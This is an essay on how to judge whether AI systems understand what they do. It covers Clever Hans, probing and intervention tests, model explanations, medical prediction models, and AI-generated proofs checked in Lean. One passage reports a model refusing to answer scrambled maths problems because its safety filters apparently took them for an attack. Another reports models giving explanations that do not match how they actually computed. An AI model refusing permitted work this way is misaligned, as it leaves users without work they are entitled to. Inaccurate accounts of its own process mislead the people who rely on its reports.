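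Success on a new kind of task can mislead because a shortcut may work there too. Hans moved easily from sums to dates to musical notes, which made him look more intelligent, but in every subject he relied on the same movement of the questioner's head to know when to stop. Failure can also mislead. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examines models that form an internal map of an unfamiliar structure from their input and then have difficulty using it for a new task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples of the new task can get models to use such maps. A researcher who gave no examples might wrongly conclude that the models had formed no map.

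### Changing the internal parts

Intervening on a network's internal activity can sometimes distinguish between mechanisms that would give the same answers on every question asked, which the first two kinds of test cannot do. It can also show that the network uses the information a probe has found, as editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board did.

An intervention is informative only if it changes what the researcher meant to change. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes two useful checks: comparing each edit with a random one of the same size and looking for damage elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, edits meant to replace one concept with another scored 0.56 on a measure of the intended effect, and random edits did much worse. But the concept edits also spoiled 21% of the model's correct answers about a third concept.

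Pfungst's first blinders for the horse Hans were too small to reliably block his view of the questioner. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests where he clearly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 where he might have been peering over the edge. Anyone who counted all 64 as blind tests, as von Osten did, would have found Hans right about half the time and concluded that he did not need to see the questioner.

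Even when an intervention's results perfectly match one proposed mechanism, they may not rule out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks. One task was to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for the first input alone and the second alone. They tested a network against two candidate algorithms for this task. For each algorithm, changing the parts of the network that supposedly carried out its steps had exactly the predicted effects.

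The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. No one can do that with a large language model, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. Barez and colleagues note that in larger models, researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. They regard these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

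### Asking for an explanation

Asking for an explanation is the easiest of the four tests, and it is most useful when the explanation is wrong. In the ConceptARC study, the models' explanations revealed many of their shortcuts. A correct explanation rules out less. It shows that the system, unlike the chicken sexer, can give an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what the system did. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was correct arithmetic, but it was not how the model had added the numbers.

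A system may also explain a concept correctly but be unable to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were right. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed on about 40% of requests to produce an example and 40% of requests to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme.

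These models are old, and newer ones may do much better. But the result still shows why a definition that would reassure a teacher that a pupil understands a concept may be weak evidence that a model understands it, since the model's training text contains a great many definitions.

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) applied this check to models that analyse chess positions. Altering the intermediate steps had a much larger effect on the predictions of a model whose training had checked those steps than on those of a model trained by imitation and then ordinary reinforcement learning. The check helps to rule out written reasoning that has no effect on the answer, but it does not rule out bad reasoning, since an answer can depend entirely on a mistaken step.

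### When failure hides competence

By Bayes' rule, a wrong answer also counts against competence only if a competent system would have been less likely than an incompetent one to give it. In the AIME experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, as much as that of the weakest models, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. If it would have refused whether or not it could solve the problems, its refusals are not evidence of how well it can do mathematics.

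In one river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study from Apple, reported that reasoning models failed at this puzzle as the number of pairs grew. But the boat held only three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs, so even a perfect reasoner would have failed in those cases.

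*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, and the model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The Apple researchers replied by restricting their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and still found that models failed early.

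The same Apple study used the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Eight disks take at least 255 moves, and critics suggested that models failed only because the full answer was too long to write out. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to struggle at about eight disks. The length of the answer therefore doesn't explain all of the reported failure, at least for models of that generation.

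Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything that hinders performance without being part of the competence. The form of a question can hinder performance in this way. Small language models may do badly when asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, yet assign a higher probability to the correct sentence. Too little computation can also hinder performance. On the original wording of the queue problems, GPT-5.4 was right 77% of the time when it answered without reasoning and 98% at low reasoning effort. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares a model's failure to count the letters in "strawberry" to a problem of perception, because the model receives the word in chunks rather than as separate letters.

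Psychologists have had the same argument about babies. Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. Later researchers suggested that the infants know this but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements.

Blaming a failure on an auxiliary factor requires separate evidence, because otherwise any failure could be explained away. One can test the explanation by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether performance improves. GPT-5.4 does improve when given time to reason, but asking it for the Tower of Hanoi moves in short stages mostly doesn't help.

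### The same tests for people

Someone may object that all this holds machines to a higher standard than people. Mathematics examiners do not alter the questions in 13 ways or intervene on students' neurons before awarding a degree. People also take shortcuts and misreport their reasons. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's method because people use a different one. A model that adds by a method people don't use is still competent at addition if that method is fully general.

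Some of the difference in treatment is reasonable, because examiners know a lot about how students go wrong. But they could be mistaken about this. *Wrong for the Right Reason?* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2025) compares how models and people answered questions about everyday situations. The models were sometimes right for the wrong reason, and some of their worst mistakes resembled human ones. The researchers conclude that some established tests of human understanding may not show what psychologists thought they showed. If a model can pass such a test by surface association, perhaps a person can too.

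The best reply to the objection is to give people the same tests. Psychologists who study infants already accept that they have to do this. In 2007 researchers showed babies one puppet helping a climber up a hill and another pushing it down, and reported that the babies preferred the helper. A second team noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top only after being helped, and found that the babies' choices followed the bouncing. The original team disputed this, but in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

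A fair comparison of test results requires matching conditions as well as matching questions. In one comparison of people and language models on deeply nested sentences, people did better, but only they had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Researchers can match the conditions and still disagree about what a result shows. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet, and people did much better than GPT models. The models' defenders replied that the new alphabet required counting positions, which those models did badly for unrelated reasons, while people could look back at the letters. Researchers could test this reply by giving the models a counting tool and having people remember the alphabet.

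Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that people and models fail at different parts of the same tests, so comparing total scores can hide each one's weaknesses. The PotARCin study has no human results for its five further tasks. People who can solve an ARC puzzle might also fail to write a program for its rule, and until someone tests them, the models' drop from 84–89% is not evidence that people understand the puzzles better.

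## When reliable success without understanding is enough

Most airline passengers could not explain how a wing produces lift, but they board because flying has an excellent safety record. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theoretical computer scientists, uses this example against mathematicians who put too much weight on provable guarantees for machine learning. The example is a good one, but engineers understand the planes they design, and investigators find out why planes crash. It is harder to say when a good record justifies trust in a computer whose workings nobody can follow.

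### Trusting a computation from outside

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if human limitations prevent the person from ever knowing all of this. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain that following a computation requires access to every step and the ability to check them all. Someone who knows a processor's circuits well could do this for a program that prints "hello world", but not for most scientific simulations. A program with only 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion possible paths, and checking one path a second would take 34 years.

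Julian Newman blames opacity on bad software engineering and thinks well-designed programs are not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, so that programmers working at one level can ignore the level below.

If people had to check every step of a simulation before believing its results, they could hardly ever believe them. Durán and Formanek instead apply Goldman's reliabilism to computers. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They can establish its reliability from outside, using four sources:

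- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the knowledge of experts

Computational reliabilism requires more than a good record. Temp's broken thermometer has a perfect record, but an expert who took it apart would find the fault.

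In 2021 Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma extended the view to medical AI. They argued that doctors can be justified in trusting a reliable program's results without seeing how it reached them, but still have to deliberate about what to do for the patient. This is a bigger step than it may seem, because physicists write the equations in a climate simulation and have independent reasons to believe them, whereas nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows. Experts therefore know less about the network, so trust in it has to depend more on tests and past performance.

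### What a record covers

Suppose a program has handled 3,000 cases without an error. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean record would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 3,000 cases without an error, one can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. In general, n cases without an error support an error rate below about 3/n. But this assumes that future cases will come from the same mixture as past ones.

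Suppose another program is wrong in 1% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones. If one case in a hundred is unusual, the program is wrong about 1.5% of the time. If thirty in a hundred are unusual, it is wrong about 16% of the time, although the program has not changed.

A prediction program can score much lower in an independent test than its developer reported. A 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the program gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. The developer had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would give 50%. The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap.

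A reliabilist can answer that people should rely on a record of success only in conditions like those that produced it. That is sensible, but the record doesn't show which conditions are alike. The navy needed at least a rough idea of what its earlier success with lemons had depended on to see that limes differed in the way that mattered.

### Predicting and intervening

Using a prediction can change the conditions. The standard example comes from a project in the 1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the project in 2015. On the same kind of measure that Wong's team used, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77.

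Another model, which learned readable rules from the same data, included a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care reduced their death rate below that of other patients.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks an intervention:

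P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.20

A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk of death is accurate for the patients in the hospital's records. But if doctors sent such patients home because of the low score, 20% would die. Another ten thousand records of patients who received the usual care would make the 5% estimate more precise, but would not reveal the 20% risk for patients sent home.

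The team decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

Those models are long obsolete. By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had trained a model that was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried, and doctors could see each factor's effect on risk in a graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but doctors could now see this and correct it.

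Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in 2025 that a related problem affects the records hospitals collect after they start using a model. A harmful model can still look accurate in those records. Suppose doctors withhold a treatment from patients who a model predicts will die soon. Without the treatment these patients do die soon, so the predictions come true, even if the treatment would have helped these patients most. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the harm, but a trial could, by comparing patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't.

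### Opacity or missing evidence

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on our understanding of the world through machine learning models is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about. She argues that opacity is usually not what limits this understanding, so it may not be to blame for the pneumonia problem.

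One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters on a board move if too few of their neighbours are the same colour. The board soon divides into blocks of one colour, even if the rule allows every counter to stay in a fairly mixed area. Someone who doesn't know how the model was programmed can still learn from it how mild preferences might produce segregation. To explain segregation in a real city, they would also need evidence that people there move for similar reasons.

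Sullivan makes the same point about neural networks. One network classifies photographs of skin lesions, and doctors already have good evidence linking a lesion's appearance to cancer. Another guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its creators took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network might have been responding to grooming and pose. The two networks are about equally opaque, but only the first has well-supported links to its subject.

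The pneumonia case partly supports Sullivan. The rule about asthma was readable, but doctors needed a fact about hospitals to interpret it. However, opacity also mattered, because the researchers noticed the problem only when a readable model learned the same pattern.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that Sullivan's claim depends on what understanding means. They accept it for a weak kind of understanding but not for explanatory understanding, which they think people cannot get from a network they do not understand. This seems right by Grimm's standard. A doctor may have excellent evidence that a lesion's appearance indicates cancer, yet be unable to say which change in its appearance would have changed the network's answer. She can rely on the diagnosis without knowing what it depends on.

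### Skill with an opaque tool

People can gain practical abilities as well as explanations from an opaque system. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) describes a kind of understanding that consists in being able to do things. On this account, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her purposes, and deserves credit for gaining them.

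Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Someone with good eyesight can see everything in an X-ray image, but a radiologist has learned through deliberate practice to find the tumour in it. She understands such images to some extent, even if she can't describe her method in detail. A skill is better developed if it still works when the environment changes. On at least one version of the account, a skill doesn't require a correct theory, so chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, could still have pragmatic understanding of combustion.

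By this standard, a trained chicken sexer has pragmatic understanding of chicks, although she doesn't understand why her judgements are right. The naval surgeon who believed in the acid theory had some skill in preventing scurvy, but that skill was not robust, since it failed when limes replaced lemons.

Other philosophers have proposed using the same test of scientific understanding for people and AI systems, including whether they can give good explanations and correctly infer what would happen in other circumstances. Stuart objects that a machine could have these abilities without having skills in the relevant sense, because skills require intentional practice. Stuart does not think that current or near-future algorithms can act intentionally or deserve praise. But people can use an algorithm's abilities to improve their own skills, whether they treat it as a tool or a collaborator. A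 chemist who spends a year comparing a network's suggestions with her own experiments may become much better at designing molecules, while a colleague who just orders whatever the network recommends may learn very little.

Requiring credit makes the account fit human science well but makes its verdict on machines less informative. Suppose lightning created a chemist with the same skill as the one who practised for a year. She would not deserve credit for that skill, so she would lack pragmatic understanding, although she could handle every new molecule equally well. Whether a machine will cope with new conditions depends on how robust its abilities are, regardless of whether it deserves credit for them.

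### A theorem checked by computer

In most of these cases, reliable success still leaves some risk of error. In some recent mathematical examples, AI has removed almost all of that risk, but people are only beginning to understand the results.

One of them concerns two numbers that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, or matrix. If the rows of a 2 × 2 matrix are a, b and c, d, then:

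determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The permanent and determinant of a larger matrix both use every product formed by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a standard shortcut finds its determinant in a few thousand steps. The best known methods for an n × n permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million for a 20 × 20 matrix and doubles with each added row and column.

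In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. This is equivalent to saying that the problem classes VP and VNP are different. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI released another a few hours later.

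Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's result. For some positive constant c, and with logarithms to base 2, the number of steps for large matrices is at least:

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

The exponent of n on the right, c(log n)^(1/3), increases without limit as n grows, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number.

Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof's logic. A proof written for people skips obvious steps, but as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, Lean requires every step to be written out. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines.

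Lean's check removes luck about whether the theorem is true. If the paper had contained a gap, a person who believed the theorem only because a model had written a convincing paper might have been right by accident. Lean would have rejected such a proof. Belief based on Lean's check therefore meets even Pritchard's wider safety condition, because the same method would not easily have led to a false belief about another theorem.

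People still have to make sure the Lean statement is the one they meant. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that a translation mistake could lead Lean to verify a different theorem. A reader can guard against this by checking the definitions and the final statement, which are much shorter than the proof.

Lean checks the proof itself, which gives better evidence than a record of earlier successes. Mathematicians have begun to rely on such records too. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he now assumes any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, though people may take years to understand it.

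### Who understands the proof

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student on a difficult manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". He was much like Grimm's pupil with the proof, except that Fortnow had verified the steps himself. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

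Anthropic credits its proof to an internal version of Claude. According to Faisal, the company said when it released the proof that no human mathematician had checked it. So for a short time, people had a proof of the theorem that perhaps none of them understood.

Experts soon understood some of the proof. Within a day, Fortnow could explain that it splits into two cases. One uses rank, a measure of how much independent information a matrix contains. The other uses diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

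Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, prefaces his description of both proofs with "From what little I understand so far". He thinks diagonalization explains how they avoid one of the known barriers, which are results showing that whole families of methods must fail on problems of this kind. He suspects there is also an explanation for how they avoid a second barrier, but says he doesn't yet know how to give it.

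Grimm's what-if questions help show what is missing when someone knows a theorem without understanding why it holds. In a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A proof that the permanent is hard must therefore depend on 1 + 1 not being 0. Anyone who knows the theorem can see that the result would change in this system, but someone who understands why it holds should also be able to point to the step in the proof that would fail.

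Whether Claude understands why the theorem holds is a separate question. Unlike the pupil, Claude had to find the steps, but a system could do that by proposing many steps and keeping those that passed a check, with little grasp of how they fit together. The finished proof would look the same either way. Better evidence would come from asking the model which step fails when 1 + 1 = 0, having it adapt the argument to a problem it has not seen, or looking for the main ideas in its internal activity.

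AI models have shown some ability to reorganize another proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra for a reasonable statement of what one part achieved, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the same proof and got one. A model that can do this is doing more than repeating the proof, though a good exposition is weaker evidence of understanding than success with a changed problem.

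Moshkovitz also suspects there may be a more natural proof. If she is right, that proof might explain the result much better without making it any more certain.

Simpler proofs can follow quickly. In late October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem always takes exponentially long to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best numerical bounds. They gave up some precision to make the main idea clearer, as Elgin recommends when choosing between models, although here nobody had to accept a falsehood.

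A correct proof used to be good evidence that its author understood it, but AI has weakened that evidence. Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) quotes a statement on hiring from a group of theoretical computer scientists, who recommend considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and testing the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before.

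### When a record is enough

Whether someone can rely on unexplained success depends on the conditions in which she uses it and what she wants it for.

| Case | Stable surroundings | Quick and honest feedback | Tolerable errors | No need to intervene or extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting chicks | Yes | Yes, as the chicks grow | Yes | Yes |
| The navy's lemon juice | Only until the change to limes | No, scurvy takes months | No | No, once suppliers changed |
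| The pneumonia network | No, using it could change patients' care | No, if treatment follows the prediction | No | No |
| VP ≠ VNP, checked in Lean | Yes | Yes, Lean checks the proof | Errors are very unlikely | Only for people who just use the theorem |

The conditions that the hidden mechanism depends on need to stay stable, and people who don't know the mechanism may not know what those conditions are. Feedback partly makes up for this ignorance. If a hatchery started buying a new breed and its sexer's accuracy fell, the mistakes would become obvious within weeks as the chicks grew, and the hatchery could retrain her. The navy's feedback was too slow for this. Feedback is misleading when a prediction helps to bring about the outcome it predicts, as when doctors expect a patient to die, withhold treatment, and the patient dies as a result.

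How good a record has to be depends on the cost of an error. If each correct answer brings a benefit B and each error does harm H, relying on the system is worthwhile on average when its error rate is below:

B/(B + H)

If the benefit is 1 and the harm is 999, the limit on the error rate is 0.1%, and about 3,000 cases without an error would be just enough to support it. If the harm is a million, it would take about three million. No realistic record can show that a new system is safe enough if one mistake could be catastrophic, so people need another source of confidence, such as a proof, a way to undo the mistake or knowledge of how the system works.

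A record of success is also little help in predicting what will happen when someone interferes with the process or tries to extend it. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that work on how people understand programs can help address the complaint that OpenAI's proofs give no insight. Letovsky's own research involved recording programmers as they thought aloud while maintaining software. The comparison with programs is useful because a person can run a program for years without knowing how it works, but someone who has to change it needs to know what each part does.

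People can therefore need different things from the same success. Passengers can rely on the safety record of planes, but that record is not enough for an engineer who wants to alter the wing. A mathematician who needs VP ≠ VNP as a step in another argument can cite it. One who hopes to settle the more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, has to know how far the new method extends.

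Fortnow thinks the method cannot deal with the full power of ordinary computers, and that P versus NP is still "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson wrote a day later that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away, although the recent pace of AI results seems to have influenced him more than this method. They agree that VP ≠ VNP is true. To find out whether its proof can help with P versus NP, someone has to work out which steps would still hold if a computation could use an ordinary computer's logical operations as well as addition and multiplication.
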